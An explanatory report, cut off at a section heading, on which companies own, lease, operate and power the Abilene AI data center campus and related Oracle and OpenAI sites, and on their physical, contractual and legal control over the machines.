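# Who controls an AI campus: landowners, developers, operators and tenants

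## The parties at Abilene, from the land to the model

An AI campus is one site with several data center buildings that share land, power and often an operator. The buildings house the chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), that AI companies use to train and run their models. The company whose models run there often owns neither the chips nor the land. One firm may hold the land, another the buildings, and a third may buy the chips and rent them out. Each has some control over the machines, and it is not obvious which of them could decide whether the machines run.

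The best-known campus of this kind is at Abilene, a city in west Texas. It has eight buildings with about four million square feet of floor space and a planned power capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, roughly what 900,000 houses use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained its GPT-6 Astra model there, but it is the last in a chain of companies that starts with a Texas landowner.

### Up the chain

The landowner is Lancium, which prepares sites for data centers that need a great deal of electricity. Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, describes Lancium's part as ending once it has found the land and provided the power infrastructure, which at Abilene includes two large substations. The companies that build on the land lease it from Lancium under a ground lease, a long lease in which the lessee builds and holds the buildings, according to Bisnow's *New Data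 Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*. Bisnow does not say which company signed the lease. Published figures for the site range from 900 to 1,400 acres, perhaps because some writers count the leased parcel and others the larger tract that Lancium has assembled.

Crusoe is the developer, the company that designs and builds the data center and sometimes runs it afterwards. It began in 2018 as a cryptocurrency miner, powering its computers with natural gas that would otherwise have been flared, and in May 2025 its leaders said they had never built anything close to Abilene's size. Crusoe planned to stay after construction. Its lawyers at Paul Hastings (2024) described the first two buildings as "designed, built, and managed by Crusoe", and CommercialSearch's *$3.4B Joint Venture Funds AI Data Center Development* also names Crusoe as their operator. On that evidence,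 Crusoe is also the facility operator, the company whose staff run the building's power, cooling and physical security. Both descriptions cover only the first two buildings, but Crusoe is the likely operator of the other six as well.

Crusoe holds the buildings with two partners: Blue Owl Capital, a New York asset manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a young firm that advises on data center deals and invests in them. Crusoe (2024) announced the joint venture in October 2024. It grew to $15 billion of debt and equity when the partners financed the second phase in May 2025, with JPMorgan Chase arranging the construction loans. The partners' roles differ slightly between the two phases. CommercialSearch names Blue Owl's funds and Primary as the sponsors (the investors behind a project) of the first two buildings. For the six later buildings, Husch Blackwell, another law firm that worked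 for Crusoe, names Crusoe as a sponsor too. Primary put in comparatively little money. Its managing director, John Sheputis, told Bisnow that its contribution was to bring the tenant, the developer and the lenders together.

Investors in a project like this usually hold it through a property company, which keeps the project's buildings, lease and debt separate from its sponsors' other business. Under that arrangement, a failure at Abilene would not automatically harm Blue Owl's other funds, and a failure elsewhere at Crusoe would not automatically harm Abilene. Blue Owl has more or less bought a stream of rent, and part-ownership does not mean that it runs anything. In *Owl Insights Net Lease and Digital Infrastructure*, which covers its data center leases in general, Blue Owl tells investors that its real estate business takes on no risk from construction, power delivery or operating costs.

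Oracle, the software and cloud company, rents the site on a 15-year lease. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) identifies the tenant only as a Fortune 100 "hyperscaler" (a very large cloud company) that has taken the whole campus, with its 32 data halls, on a long lease. Oracle is also the compute supplier, the company that installs servers and sells their use. The Financial Times reported in May 2025, in a passage quoted in Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, that Oracle planned to spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for Abilene. Oracle pays no cash for large data center facilities until the developer has delivered them in working order, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure*, so others bear the cost of unfinished buildings.

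OpenAI is the end user, the AI company whose models run on the servers. According to the reports Siegler quotes, it rents chips or computing power, which gives it a claim to a service but no obvious claim to the halls. Siegler calls its deal with Oracle a sublease, which can mislead because a subtenant takes over part of a tenant's right to occupy a building. The form of cloud service that leaves the most to the customer is bare metal, in which the customer rents whole servers and installs and controls the software on them. Such a customer can start and stop its own work from anywhere and may never enter the building.

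The companies have announced these deals but have not published the contracts, so some of the payments in the table are inferred from how the deals are structured and are marked as such.

| Party | Owns | Rents | Pays | Receives money from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancium | The land and power infrastructure | Nothing known | Its own financiers | The ground lessee (inferred) |
| Crusoe | A share of the venture | Nothing known in its own name | Builders and equipment makers (inferred) | The venture, for building and running the site (inferred) |
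| Venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary | The eight buildings | The land, from Lancium | Lancium and Crusoe (both inferred); the lenders behind the JPMorgan loans | Oracle |
| Oracle | The servers and their chips | The eight buildings, for 15 years | The venture for the buildings; Nvidia for the chips | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Its models and software | Computing power, from Oracle | Oracle | Its customers and investors |

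### Owners, operators and Stargate

Published accounts disagree about who owns the campus. The Financial Times called Crusoe and Blue Owl the site's owners. The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre* refers to a "Crusoe-owned data centre". Souders, an Oracle executive, wrote of "Oracle's data center in Abilene" in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (2026). Lockwood, who keeps public notes on the Stargate sites, names Lancium as the owner.

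Most of this disagreement goes away once the land, buildings and chips are considered separately. A ground lease separates ownership of the land from ownership of the buildings on it, so Lancium can own the land while the venture owns the buildings. The chips inside belong to a third party, Oracle. Calling Crusoe and Blue Owl "the site's owners" is right only if "site" means the buildings and not the land, and even then it leaves out Primary. Oracle's phrase fits the machines and the lease.

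The verb "operate" is even more ambiguous, because sources apply it to four different companies. Raffetto (2025), in *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings*, names Lancium as the campus operator, while CommercialSearch names Crusoe. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) describes Oracle as operating the facilities as part of its cloud. Baxtel's industry directory entry *OpenAI* lists OpenAI as the operator, though the same page says OpenAI does not own the real estate. All four companies operate something, since Lancium looks after the land and substations, Crusoe the pumps and doors, Oracle the servers, and OpenAI its own jobs. Only Crusoe is the facility operator in the sense defined above, because it looks after the pumps and doors.

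The name Stargate can refer to a $500 billion programme to build AI data centers across the United States, to a company of the same name or, casually, to the Abilene campus itself. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025) wrongly calls it a federal government initiative. President Trump presented the programme at the White House, but OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, lead and back it. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Stargate company, formed earlier that year, had not invested in the Abilene site. It may have invested since, but that would not by itself make it the landlord, the tenant or the owner of the chips, so the name is a poor guide to who controls what at Abilene.

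### How the chain came about

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was in line to use these buildings before OpenAI. Crusoe announced the project in June 2024 without naming a tenant, and construction began the same month. At the time, xAI had a prospective deal with Oracle to use Abilene for its Colossus supercomputer. By Siegler's account, Musk lost patience with the pace of construction, and in July 2024 xAI was leaving the deal to build its own data center.

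Under the next plan, as Raffetto recounts, Oracle would lease the buildings and sublease them to Microsoft, which would make them available to OpenAI. Microsoft was then OpenAI's main source of computing power. It decided against taking on the lease, according to Siegler, and is not part of the present chain. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, with Abilene as its first site.

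Outsiders could not see this happen. Two months after the announcement, Raffetto could report only that the contract was believed to have moved to Stargate, and Crusoe would not say whether the six new buildings were for Stargate or another project. By late May 2025, Bisnow identified Oracle as the tenant and OpenAI as the end user.

Only the parties at the top of the chain changed. The intended user changed from xAI to OpenAI, and Microsoft was a middleman for a time, while Lancium, Crusoe and Oracle kept their roles. Microsoft has since returned to Abilene, agreeing to lease the neighbouring buildings that Oracle and OpenAI had declined, as The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind* reported. It deals directly with Crusoe there.

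### How much of the campus is running

The partners planned to finish all eight buildings by the middle of 2026, but they were late. Oracle began bringing in Nvidia racks in June 2025, and at the end of that September Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was running on Oracle's cloud. In June 2026 Oracle reported in *From the Q4 Earnings Call* that it had delivered 42 percent of Abilene's capacity. On 10 September 2026 Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that the customer had received six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts and 75 percent of the total capacity. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* records his remarks and a figure of 131,000 GPUs for that quarter at Abilene alone.

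The 618 megawatts are well below the campus's 1.2 gigawatts because the two figures measure different things. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page where the research institute Epoch AI tracks the site through satellite images and filings, lists 103 megawatts for computing equipment in each building, or 824 megawatts for all eight. The 1.2 gigawatts presumably include cooling and the site's other needs.

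It is less certain whether the last two buildings are running. Epoch AI lists them as operational from 1 November 2026, but it gets that date by assuming that Building 8 would take as long to finish as Building 3 did. Its estimates for Abilene have run a little early before. It counted four buildings, half the campus, as operational in late May 2026, but Oracle's own figure in June was the 42 percent. In a statement of 20 November 2026, Oracle called the campus "nearly complete", which suggests some work remained. Six buildings can safely be counted as running, and the other two were at or near handover.

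"Delivered" can mean either of two handovers at Abilene. Crusoe passes a finished building to Oracle, and Oracle later passes working servers to OpenAI. Magouyrk spoke of delivery to the customer, and Epoch AI takes him to mean that the chips were in place and ready for use. OpenAI has nothing in a building that it could start or stop until Oracle hands over the servers.

### Three kinds of control

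Physical control is the ability to start or stop the machines by acting on power, cooling, network or hardware, with or without permission. Early in 2026, winter weather affected some of the liquid cooling machinery at Abilene, and buildings went offline for days, The Business Times reported. Oracle's lease and OpenAI's claim to the computing power remained in force throughout, but neither could keep the servers in those buildings running. A person with access to the same machinery could cause the same outage on purpose.

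Contractual control is a right under an agreement to run, suspend, take back or end the use of the compute. Oracle's lease is the clearest example. Crusoe and its partners own the eight buildings, but for 15 years they cannot simply let them to a higher bidder. Next door, where Oracle and OpenAI never signed a lease, Crusoe could turn to Microsoft. Parties can also use contract rights to apply pressure over a site that is far from running. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, reported that in September 2026 Oracle sent the developer such a notice over energy delays. Force majeure is the contract term for events outside a party's control that change what it owes.

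Legal control rests on property law, insolvency law or public authority as well as on the parties' agreement. For example, Lockwood's notes record a January 2025 application for a 360.5-megawatt gas plant at Abilene. Plants of this kind need a state air permit, a requirement that Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI could not have waived by agreement among themselves. But Oracle (2025), in a fact sheet on its Stargate sites, says that Abilene draws mainly on the Texas grid and that the gas plant will eventually serve as backup. A refusal would therefore have deprived the campus of backup power, and perhaps delayed it by some months, but would not have cut off its main supply.

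Different parties can hold these three powers because each has a different origin. Physical control comes from having the staff, keys and passwords. Contractual control comes from signed agreements, which ordinarily bind only those who signed them. If the reported structure is right, OpenAI's claim is against Oracle, and OpenAI may have no direct claim against the Crusoe technician who looks after the chillers. Legal control can belong to someone outside the project, such as a regulator or a bankruptcy judge. The technician can therefore shut down a building without any right to do so, and a lender may have the right to take over a building that it doesn't know how to run.

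When a company loses its compute or gives it up, the chips do not necessarily shut down. Oracle rents its machines to many customers and moves capacity between them, so another customer's jobs may be running on the same chips soon afterwards. Magouyrk said in September that the GPUs whose contracts came up for renewal that quarter had been rented again, to the same customers or to new ones, at prices 20 percent above the old contracts.

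Contracts for computing power distinguish between suspension and termination. A suspension temporarily stops service while the contract stays in force, and the customer can expect its machines back once it has fixed the problem, such as an unpaid bill. A termination ends the contract and the customer's right to use the compute, which frees the supplier to find another customer. Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, which means the customer can halt its own work at any time but must still pay for the capacity it has reserved.

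Curtailment is a reduction in a site's electricity use that a utility or grid operator orders, or that the site has agreed to with them in advance. It can force servers to slow down or stop even when every company in the chain wants them to run, unless the site has enough power of its own.

The remaining three terms apply when someone in the chain cannot pay. A backstop is a third party's promise to cover a tenant's or lessee's payments if it defaults. It gives the landlord less reason to evict a failing tenant, so the machines are more likely to stay on. A step-in right lets a lender or guarantor take the defaulting party's place in a contract, so that the contract stays in force. A non-disturbance agreement protects the tenant. It is the lender's promise that a tenant in good standing may stay if the lender forecloses on the landlord. If the Abilene venture stopped paying its lenders, they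 might foreclose, seizing the buildings that secure the debt. Oracle could then face a new landlord who wanted it gone, even if it had always paid its rent on time. Oracle has good reason to want a non-disturbance agreement, because tens of billions of dollars of its chips are inside buildings it does not own.

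## Land and electricity: who can cut the supply

Electricity reaches the chips at Abilene through a series of switches, and anyone who opens one cuts the supply to everything beyond it. Several companies own and operate parts of that route. Some could black out the whole campus and others only a single building.

### From the transmission line to the building

Electricity reaches the Abilene campus from a high-voltage transmission line. Baxtel's *Lancium*, a directory entry on the campus, lists AEP Texas as the utility. AEP Texas delivers electricity but does not sell it, since customers in most of Texas buy power from a separate retailer. In an emergency, AEP Texas takes instructions from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages the grid for most of the state. ERCOT tells the utilities how much demand to cut, and they open breakers, which are switches built to interrupt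 very large currents, from their control rooms.

Lancium built a 200-megawatt substation to lower the voltage of the Abilene campus's supply, and by March 2025 it had started on a one-gigawatt substation, according to DCOA (2025), the city's development corporation. Together they match the campus's planned 1.2 gigawatts, so losing the larger one would leave about a sixth of the supply. Baxtel reports that the contractor Mortenson finished energizing a 345-kilovolt substation there in March 2026. Utilities normally keep a breaker on their side of the connection to a customer's substation. If AEP Texas has one at Abilene, either it or Lancium can cut the connection on its own.

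Cables run from the substation to the buildings. Each building has switchgear, a set of breakers that divides the supply among the data halls, the cooling and everything else. The venture that owns the buildings presumably owns the switchgear too, and Crusoe's technicians operate it. They can turn off one hall and leave the next one running, which is much harder to do from the transmission line.

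| Point on the route | Owner | Who works the switches | When they may open the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | AEP Texas (inferred) | AEP Texas, on ERCOT's instructions in an emergency | Grid emergencies, repairs, danger, or unpaid bills |
| Campus substations | Lancium | Lancium or its contractor (inferred) | Repairs and danger; anything more depends on unpublished agreements |
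| On-site gas plant | Unclear | Unclear | Repairs, danger, or the limits of its air permit |
| Building switchgear | The venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary (inferred) | Crusoe | Repairs and danger; anything more depends on the unpublished lease |

Every operator on the route may open a circuit to prevent injury or fire, without contacting OpenAI first. This permission lapses once the danger has passed, so anyone who wanted to keep the campus without power for weeks would need another legal ground.

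### What the landowner can do

Lancium has two different positions at Abilene. It is the landlord, and it owns the substations.

A landowner who grants a ground lease keeps title to the land and the right to collect rent but gives up possession, often for decades. During the lease, the lessee can keep the landowner out much as it could keep out a stranger, except for agreed inspections. Lawyers call this the right of quiet enjoyment. When the lease ends, the landowner usually gets back the land and whatever the lessee has built on it.

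If the lessee stops paying rent, the landowner typically has to notify the lessee and its lenders and allow time for payment. The lenders have a strong reason to pay the rent themselves, since the buildings that secure their loans would otherwise go to the landowner. Only after that can the landowner end the lease and ask a court for possession. Even then, the landowner would probably want to keep the machines running to attract a new lessee, since it would earn nothing from a campus that was shut down. Crusoe and its partners could therefore lose the campus over unpaid rent while all the servers stay on.

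DCOA names Crusoe as the company that leases part of the campus from Lancium, though Crusoe may since have passed the lease to the venture. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm that represented Crusoe, says it negotiated "a complex ground lease" for the site. The lease is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it follows the usual pattern.

Lancium's ownership of the substations gives it more physical control than its ownership of the land does. Its staff or contractors could open a breaker and stop most of the campus within seconds. Whether they have the right to do so depends on Lancium's terms for providing the power infrastructure, which are also private. The terms probably allow outages for maintenance. They are very unlikely to let Lancium cut power to the buildings over a commercial dispute, because the venture's investors and lenders put $15 billion into the project and their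 lawyers would have looked for such a clause.

Cutting the power at Abilene would also hurt Lancium, because it would threaten the campus income Lancium needs to repay its own lenders. Lancium has raised $600 million of debt in a deal with the bank Santander, according to Pulse 2.0's *Lancium*.

Landowners differ in how much they do on a site after leasing it out. One that only collected rent would have no staff near the breakers, but at Abilene, Lancium's staff probably look after the shared electrical equipment day to day. Lancium reportedly also manages the site at Childress, another Texas campus that Crusoe is planning.

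### What the gas plant could carry

A campus with its own power station can keep running, at least partly, if its grid supply is cut. The gas plant proposed for Abilene would have a capacity of 360.5 megawatts. That is 30 percent of the 1,200 megawatts that insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) gives for all eight buildings.

An equal share of the 1,200 megawatts is 150 megawatts per building. If the grid supply stopped, the plant could carry two buildings and about 40 percent of a third. If only six buildings were drawing power, demand would be about 900 megawatts and the plant could cover 40 percent of it. These figures are optimistic because gas turbines produce less in hot weather and a careful operator keeps some capacity in reserve. The buildings would also need part of the power for cooling.

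Somebody would have to decide which buildings stayed on. Crusoe's technicians could carry out that decision at the switchgear, but Oracle's lease may give Oracle the right to make it. OpenAI could lower demand by stopping less urgent jobs.

Lancium could cut off both grid power and the gas plant if the plant's power runs through Lancium's substation. A direct connection from the plant to the buildings would give them some independence from both Lancium and AEP Texas. It is unclear how the plant is connected or who owns it. Its present use is also uncertain. Oracle's 2025 fact sheet described backup as an eventual role, so the plant can't safely be counted as a working backup for the campus today.

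### Senate Bill 6

In a severe shortage, a grid operator may have to cut off customers who have paid for uninterrupted service, or the whole grid could collapse. Engineers call this firm load shed. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, millions of Texas households lost power while nearby industrial plants kept running. Travis Kavulla, an executive at the power company NRG, told Utility Dive that a new state law could prevent a repeat.

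The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), usually called Senate Bill 6, directs the state's regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, to write standards for connecting large electricity users to the ERCOT grid. The standards apply to sites above 75 megawatts that request a new or expanded connection, unless the commission chooses a lower threshold. Abilene's planned capacity is sixteen times the 75-megawatt threshold.

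The law's strongest provision requires utilities to have a protocol for curtailing customers served at transmission voltage during firm load shed. Any equipment this needs must be in place before the customer connects. The utility must confer with the customer "to the extent feasible" to coordinate the reduction. The provision covers only loads that connect after 31 December 2025, and it exempts critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* concludes that all other transmission-voltage loads connected after that date can be curtailed in any mandatory load shed.

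The law does not specifically require remote control, although Utility Dive's term for the hardware, "shutoff equipment", suggests a remote switch in the utility's control room. A utility could perhaps comply with a protocol under which it telephones the campus and Crusoe's technicians reduce the load. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, large customers must install the equipment, whereas the final text makes the utilities responsible for the protocol. Neither document specifies who would own the equipment or have access to it.

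Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can also have the utility order a large customer either to run its backup generators or to curtail its load. A customer with enough generation could comply without shutting down any servers. But the law does not excuse breaches of emissions limits, so a customer whose permit did not allow the generators to run would have to curtail.

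These orders apply only to customers whose backup cannot export power to the grid and can serve at least half of the demand on site. At full load, Abilene's gas plant would serve only 30 percent. It would serve half only if the campus drew 721 megawatts or less, although any other generators on the site would also count. The orders therefore do not apply to a campus with little backup, though it would be far worse off in a real blackout.

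Senate Bill 6 sets up a voluntary programme in which customers with demand of at least 75 megawatts compete to be paid for reducing it ahead of an expected emergency. A company in the chain would have to agree to take part. ERCOT gives participants at least 24 hours' notice, and they must then keep their demand down until the alert ends or they can safely return. The law excludes customers that already cut their use when wholesale prices rise, because the programme would otherwise pay for reductions that would happen anyway.

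It is hard to tell how much of this applies to Abilene, because the campus connected in stages. The first two buildings were running in September 2025 and appear to fall outside the load-shedding provision. The other six are less clear, because Mortenson finished energizing the large substation in March 2026, three months after the cut-off. If a load counts as connected only when it can draw power, some or all of these six are probably covered. But the whole campus may be exempt if the provision goes by the date of the site's first connection or of its agreement with the utility.

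The order to run backup generators depends instead on whether the customer has asked for a new or expanded connection under the new standards. Lancium was already building the large substation in March 2025, before the law existed, so it had presumably asked for the connection by then. That gives Abilene a better case for exemption from the backup order than from the load-shedding provision. The commission's implementing rules could settle both points. The commission opened Project No. 58317 on 30 June 2025 to write them, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, which expected the commission to have a good deal of discretion.

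Even a full exemption would not guarantee power. Texas utilities were shedding load long before Senate Bill 6, and AEP Texas could still cut off an older site, without the new protocol, if ERCOT ordered it to reduce demand. In either case, the authority to curtail comes from a shortage on the grid, so an official could not use Senate Bill 6 to stop OpenAI from training a model.

The pause on new connection approvals in Texas in August 2026 delays only campuses that are still waiting for permission to connect. Buildings that already draw power at Abilene would not lose it, but a developer planning the next campus might wait much longer to start. Land with an approved connection becomes more valuable in the meantime. That could help Lancium in its next negotiation, although the pause gives Lancium no new right to turn anything off.

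### Whose name is on the utility contract

The contract for buying electricity at Abilene is private, but much of the contract for a campus in Saline Township, Michigan, is public. Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Related Digital announced that campus in October 2025. The utility, DTE Electric, signed the contract with Green Chile Ventures LLC, which the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) identifies as a subsidiary of Oracle.

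According to DTE Electric's *Primary Supply Agreement* (2025), Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary, will lease and operate the data center and buy its electricity. Oracle guarantees the subsidiary's payments. RD Michigan Property Owner 1 LLC, the developer and landlord, makes a separate agreement with DTE about extending the power lines. OpenAI is not a party to the supply contract, so it has no right under that contract to demand electricity from DTE.

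At Saline, the power contract is in the name of Oracle's side of the chain, which therefore does not depend on a landlord to pass its money on to the utility. If the landlord bought the power, a tenant could pay every bill on time and still lose electricity because the landlord had not paid DTE. The landlord's risk at Saline is that its tenant will lose the building's power supply, so DTE must notify both the landlord and Oracle whenever it sends Green Chile Ventures a notice of default.

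If Green Chile Ventures misses a payment, it has 20 days to pay after it receives notice. If it doesn't, DTE may suspend service, or terminate the contract on five business days' notice. The power could therefore go off about three weeks after the first notice, and the contract could end about a week later. For other serious breaches, the company has 30 days to fix the problem, or 60 if it cannot do so sooner. It has ten business days to replace missing collateral. Bankruptcy counts as a default with no grace period, although a bankruptcy court might not let DTE act on it immediately.

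DTE can act more quickly if the campus breaks the operating procedures. It may then suspend service temporarily "at all times", and the clause gives the campus no time to fix the breach first. DTE blacked out most of the procedures in the public version, but they probably limit how abruptly demand may rise or fall, because the next clause protects DTE from claims over "load transients", which are sudden changes in how much power the campus draws. Large AI training jobs can cause such changes when thousands of chips start or stop together. If the procedures do limit them, the way OpenAI runs its software could lead DTE to cut off Oracle's subsidiary.

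The contract also makes it expensive to stop using electricity. It runs until February 2045 and sets a minimum monthly charge based on 80 percent of the capacity that Green Chile Ventures has committed to take. At the full 1,383 megawatts, the company would pay for about 1,106 megawatts even in a month when every server was idle. DTE Electric told the regulator that it expected the campus to reach full load in December 2027. If the campus met that date and Green Chile Ventures withdrew at the end of 2030, the company would owe the minimum charges for another seven years.

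The terms for grid emergencies appear milder. If MISO, the regional grid operator, warns of a shortage, DTE passes the warning on and Green Chile Ventures must make reasonable efforts to stay within its committed capacity. A campus already within that limit would not have to reduce its use. But DTE's general emergency procedures apply at all times, and the contract largely protects DTE from claims for damages if it interrupts the supply.

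The regulator added conditions beyond those in the contract when it approved the deal in December 2025. T&D World's *Michigan Regulators Approve DTE Data Center Power Contracts with Added Ratepayer Protections* (2025) reports that these conditions "prioritize load reductions during emergencies". Since they were meant to protect other customers, the data center would presumably lose power before households did. The regulator also made DTE responsible for any costs it cannot recover from Green Chile Ventures, which gives DTE a strong reason to act quickly on an unpaid bill.

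The Saline campus will have little backup generation of its own. According to ENR, its plans include 12 emergency generators, while a comparable data center would need nearly 600. The developers are relying on batteries for the rest of the backup power. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC goes big on batteries* (2026) describes the storage projects for the campus as owned and operated by DTE. DTE will therefore run both the main supply and most of the reserve, which would give it more physical control than AEP Texas has over a campus with its own gas plant.

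None of this has been tested yet, because DTE expects the campus to start drawing power only in January 2027. The contracts might also change, because the state's attorney general appealed their approval in April 2026 and asked for a full hearing (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Files Appeal of MPSC Approval of DTE's Saline Data Center*, 2026).

### A county that owns a campus on paper

Green Chile Ventures also appears in the papers for Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The county is to be the formal owner, but that would not give its commissioners control of the machines.

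The county became involved through industrial revenue bonds, a way of giving a company tax breaks. The company transfers its property to the county, which leases it back. The county issues bonds to pay for the construction, and the company's rent covers the payments on them. When the bonds mature, after 30 years at most, the company gets the property back. Accounting Today's *AI data centers near tax break with $165B of phantom debt* reports that land the county owns is exempt from property tax, and that the company can buy equipment for the data center free of state sales tax.

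The bonds total $165 billion, but the county is not borrowing that money from the public. The Bond Buyer's *Bonds approved by New Mexico county for data center* reports that newly created companies involved in the project would buy them all. For the $15 billion series that pays for the power supply, Doña Ana County's *Bond Purchase Agreement* (2025) confirms that the buyer is an affiliate of the company that leases the property. The rent therefore passes between related companies. STACK Infrastructure's *Project Jupiter Investing in Doña Ana's Future* (2025), a leaflet from the project's builder, tells residents that the county spends no taxpayer money and takes on no debt.

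Doña Ana County has few powers as landlord. Its *Form of Lease Agreement Project Jupiter Series 2025A*, a draft from October 2025, covers the power supply, a private grid with generators and batteries. The draft says the county will not "operate, maintain or repair" the property. County officials may inspect the site during business hours with two weeks' written notice, but they may not enter areas the company has marked as restricted or use the equipment. The county also promises the company quiet enjoyment and cannot sell the property without the consent of the company and its lenders. The final lease has a later date and may differ in detail.

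If the company breaks the lease, the county can act, mostly by asking for money. The project's companies have promised the county and local school districts $12 million a year in place of property tax, according to *Project Jupiter's big promises are legally binding* (2025). If the company closed the plant for good in the first three years, it would have to repay all the property tax it had saved. It would have to repay 70 percent in the fourth year, 40 percent in the fifth and nothing after that. The repayment terms might discourage a shutdown, but they don't allow the county to prevent or order one.

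The draft lets the county end the lease if the company misses its yearly payment, but the company would probably keep the site. When such a lease ends, the property generally goes back to the company, which then has to pay ordinary property tax on it. Under the bond agreement, a third party holds a deed in escrow, ready to hand over. If a court struck down the county's bond ordinance, the company and the bond buyer would have that deed released. The county would lose its title and the company would lose its tax break, but the generators could keep running.

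Yucca Growth Infrastructure, which leases the private grid from the county, is the company that could actually cut the supply. It is responsible for building the grid and, under the draft lease, for operating and repairing it. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Legal Notice and Preliminary Determination for an Air Quality Permit* shows that Yucca, not the county, applied for the air permit. Green Chile Ventures has a separate lease with the county for the project's largest series of bonds, worth $125 billion according to Doña Ana County's *Lease Agreement* (2025), but its servers would depend on Yucca's generators.

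Green Chile Ventures and the other companies on the campus seem to have planned for their dependence on Yucca. If Yucca misses a yearly lease payment, the county must warn them and give them 30 days to pay it themselves before it can end the lease. This lets them protect the power supply from a dispute between Yucca and the county. If Yucca itself turned off the generators, their options would depend on their own agreements with Yucca.

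## The building and its lease: what landlord and tenant may do

At Abilene, one company owns the buildings and another rents them on a 15-year lease. The lease determines who may enter the data halls and who must keep them powered and cooled.

### Why a separate company owns the buildings

A property company keeps a project separate from its sponsors' other business. If Crusoe went bankrupt, for example, its creditors could claim its share of the venture but would have no direct claim on the buildings. Lenders can also judge the company more easily, because its books contain little more than a ground lease, the buildings, the tenant's lease and the loans. The owners can sell the whole company without having to transfer each permit and contract separately.

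The developer Applied Digital used this arrangement at Ellendale, North Dakota. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) contains its lease of a 150-megawatt building to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. One Applied Digital subsidiary owns the land and leased it to a second subsidiary on 26 August 2025. Two days later, the second subsidiary leased the building to CoreWeave. CoreWeave can claim under the lease against the second subsidiary, generally up to a fixed cap. It can claim against Applied Digital itself only because the parent company signed a guarantee.

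The Lake Mariner campus in New York has a similar chain. According to TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025), Somerset Operating Company owns about 621 acres there, and a subsidiary of the developer TeraWulf is its tenant. Another company, Akela Data, signed the agreement with Fluidstack, the tenant of the buildings, and is apparently Fluidstack's landlord.

A property company usually has no technicians, so it hires an operator. At Abilene, the operator is Crusoe. The property company's investors normally keep a vote on major decisions such as a sale, a new loan or a change of operator. Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary have not published their agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether Blue Owl could remove Crusoe as operator.

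### Who paid for Abilene

The partners raised the $15 billion in two stages. Crusoe called the first a "forward takeout", meaning that investors commit in advance to take over a project from its developer. That may be why only Blue Owl's funds and Primary sponsored the first two buildings. JPMorgan arranged a $2.3 billion loan for that stage, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). A group of lenders led by JPMorgan then provided $7.1 billion for the other six buildings, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025).

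| Project | Debt and equity | Debt | Debt share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first two buildings | $3.4 billion | $2.3 billion | 68% |
| Abilene, other six buildings | $11.6 billion | $7.1 billion | 61% |
| Abilene, all eight | $15 billion | $9.4 billion | 63% |

Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives slightly different totals of $9.6 billion in debt from JPMorgan and $5 billion in equity. These add up to $14.6 billion, so at least one figure is probably rounded or out of date. With $9.6 billion of debt, the debt share would be 64 percent. JPMorgan did not lend all of it, since other lenders joined the second loan.

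Some developers borrow a larger share. Galaxy, a digital asset company, put $350 million into the first phase of its Helios campus in west Texas and borrowed $1.4 billion, according to its lawyers at Milbank (2025). Debt made up 80 percent of that total, although part of the loan paid for refitting an existing site.

Lenders want a long lease because rent is almost the venture's only income, and each percentage point of interest on $9.4 billion costs $94 million a year. The buildings would be worth much less without a tenant, because few businesses need halls with liquid cooling and 100 megawatts of power. Construction loans usually last a few years, after which the owners have to refinance or sell, and both are much easier when the lease has a decade left.

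The tenant must also be able to pay rent throughout the lease. At Abilene the lenders depend mainly on Oracle's credit. If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, Oracle would presumably still owe its rent, and the venture could keep paying the lenders.

A tenant with weaker credit may need help. When Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, took three ten-year leases at Lake Mariner worth about $6.7 billion, Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of its obligations, equal to nearly half the rent, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). At Ellendale, the landlord and CoreWeave changed their arrangements after signing the leases. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) describes agreements of March 2026 meant to improve the credit of the tenants in two of the buildings. CoreWeave was refinancing its debt at the time.

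Banks have lent against Oracle's promises at other sites too. Bloomberg's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (September 2025) reported on a loan package for campuses in Wisconsin and Texas, about four times the size of Abilene's loans. Separate property companies offer little protection if Oracle, their shared tenant, can't pay.

### Delivery and rent

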